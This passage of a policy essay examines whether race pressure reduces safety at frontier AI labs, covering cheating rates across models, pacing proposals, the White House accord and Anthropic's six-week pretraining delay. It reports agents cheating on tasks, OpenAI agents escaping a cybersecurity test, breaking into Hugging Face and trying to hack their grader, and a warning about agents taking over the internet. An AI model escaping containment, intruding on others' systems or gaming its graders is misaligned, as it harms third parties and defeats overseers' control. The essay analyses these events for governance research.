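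*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this and says the team still exists.

OpenAI's shorter tests are the best evidence among these cases that competition makes frontier labs less careful, because people familiar with the work named competition as the cause. But there is no public record of OpenAI moving a release forward after a rival's announcement and then canceling a particular test.

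### How often the labs' agents cheat

If competition largely determined how careful labs were, models from labs in the same race should behave about equally well. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published figures on how often AI agents cheated on tasks in 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
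| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Competition might still explain some of the differences between companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have the most capable public models, which gives them the most room for safety in Armstrong's model. They also have the lowest rates, while xAI's rate is much higher.

Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, even though both come from Google and the company has the same rivals and leaders in each case. So neither race pressure nor a company's general attitude to safety can be the only cause of cheating.

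Google may have less reason to spend heavily on correcting cheating in Flash, its faster and cheaper line of models, because customers pay little for each answer. But Flash also belongs to an older generation, and a less capable model may cheat more because it cannot finish the task honestly. To find out whether the market for a model affects how much it cheats, Gray Swan would have to compare cheap and expensive models of the same age and ability.

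OpenAI's low rate could also be a response to its own failure. In the summer of 2026, its agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. They also tried to hack the program grading them. The incident gave OpenAI an unusually strong reason to train its models not to cheat. But one low score after one incident does not establish that the incident led to the low score, especially without comparable figures for OpenAI's earlier models.

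### A call for a common pace

In September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing the growth of AI capability. One was the Hugging Face incident. He warned that in 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. The other was that AI had begun to advance much faster because it was helping to build its successors. He thought an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger.

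Amodei proposed three steps. In the first, each lab gives outside evaluators employee-level access so they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for other labs. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, which may require government help because the law restricts some kinds of coordination between competitors. In the third, democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic thus acted alone on the step that would slow it little and made the limits on speed depend on others.

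The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* reports that leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Amodei within 24 hours. Connor Martin, the expert interviewed there, thinks the companies see a prisoner's dilemma, so neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down alone. Agreeing in public required very little of them. Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War* reports that other industry leaders supported stronger tests but disagreed about who should conduct them.

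On September 28, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that labs should have to document a frontier model's safety before continuing to train it by reinforcement learning. In October, it supported pacing development through government incentives and joint action by the labs in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, and promised detailed proposals soon. Anthropic's October roadmap sets January 15, 2027, as the date for its own policy framework on the pace of development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

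On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They committed to four layers of safety controls and audits, but the accord has no penalties and does not limit how fast they develop AI. Gan therefore expects it not to slow the race. All six companies are American, so the accord does not cover Chinese developers.

Outside audits could still affect Anthropic's speed. Anthropic promises to match its competitors' protections, and to delay until it can, only if it has strong evidence that all of them have contained the danger. Audits could provide some of that evidence, but they could also show that one competitor is careless, in which case the promise would not apply.

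### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from an enormous collection of text and other data. According to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company wanted better protection against theft of the model and better alignment before starting. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had caused the delay.

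He called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead over an American rival and 12 to 23 percent of a 6-to-12-month lead over Chinese models.

The effect on dangerous capabilities may be much smaller. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives an AI Futures Project estimate that the delay postpones these capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, and adds that the true figure is probably slightly higher. Anthropic continues its research during the delay, so when training starts it can use any improvements it has found.

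Another of Anthropic's measures could have a larger effect than the one-time pretraining delay because it applies to every new model. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Lifland estimates that if this continued throughout the takeoff period, AI would take about two weeks longer to fully automate AI research and about four weeks longer to be able to do nearly all white-collar work. Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

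If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make the model harder to steal, the model will be safer even if it arrives only days later. Lifland welcomes the measures but thinks that making the danger very small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China. Amodei considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

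Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety measures can keep up. This mainly affects its competition for customers. A lab can withhold a model from the public and still use it in its own research, so it can lose sales without falling behind at the frontier. A lab that is careful about what it sells may therefore still be racing internally. The pretraining delay and the waiting period, by contrast, slow frontier development itself.

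### What could explain the restraint

Anthropic's delay is hard to explain if labs only match their rivals, because no rival had announced a similar one. But, as in Armstrong's model, a company with a lead of a few months might be able to stop for six weeks and stay in first place, so the delay doesn't show that Anthropic ignores competition. It is too early to know whether OpenAI or Google will use the six weeks to catch up or will delay their own training.

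In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed a slowdown. A common speed limit can help a leader. Suppose Larkfield is two months of work ahead of a rival. If a rule makes both companies work at half speed, the rival needs four months to reach Larkfield's present position, so Larkfield has twice as long to sell a better product after each advance. Fudenberg and Koh also mention critics who warn that government intervention might mainly protect established companies. A wish to protect its lead would explain Anthropic's September proposal better than its November delay, which shortens that lead.

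A stock offering could make a company more cautious about safety or less. Investors may prefer a company that looks unlikely to cause a disaster, but they also want growth, and AI stocks fell after the labs called for a slowdown. Sam Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's offering. If he meant it, OpenAI's view of the danger was affecting its plans to sell shares, rather than the reverse.

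Beliefs about risk probably changed after the Hugging Face incident. Constantin reports that by August, OpenAI had introduced new monitoring that uses about 20 percent more computing power. That is a substantial sacrifice for a company in a close race. OpenAI did this before Amodei's proposal, so it was not just copying Anthropic's new position. Anthropic also tightened its practices after a failure that happened mainly at another company, although Anthropic had had less severe incidents of its own.

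A frightening incident both teaches a company about its models and damages its reputation, so it is hard to tell which of these drives the company's response. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly accused Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. The labs called for restraint within days. They may have taken the warning seriously, or may have wanted to reassure employees and the public.

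The labs publish some material because of legal requirements. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) released a separate governance framework to show how its practices comply with California and European Union law. But some of OpenAI's internal practices go beyond what those laws require, and no law required Anthropic to postpone its training run.

To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need dated records from inside several labs. The records would have to show when each training run began, how many staff hours and chips each test used, which known faults remained at release, and when managers learned of rivals' plans. Each explanation predicts something different:

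- If labs follow frontier rivals, tests should get shorter after news of a rival's launch and longer again when the launch slips for an unrelated reason, such as a late delivery of chips.
- If they follow application markets, tests should change when demand for a product jumps, even though no frontier rival has done anything new.
- If they act on beliefs about risk, they should take more care after an alarming private test result that no outsider knows about.
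- If they are protecting their reputations, public promises should change more than the hours spent on tests.
- If law is the main cause, changes should cluster around the dates when rules take effect and be weaker at companies that the rules do not cover.
- If a stock offering is the cause, the extra care should begin as the offering approaches and fade once the company has sold its shares.

Evaluators who work inside the labs could collect these records. But labs that admit evaluators voluntarily may already be more careful than the rest, so researchers would also need records from labs that admitted them only because a law required it.
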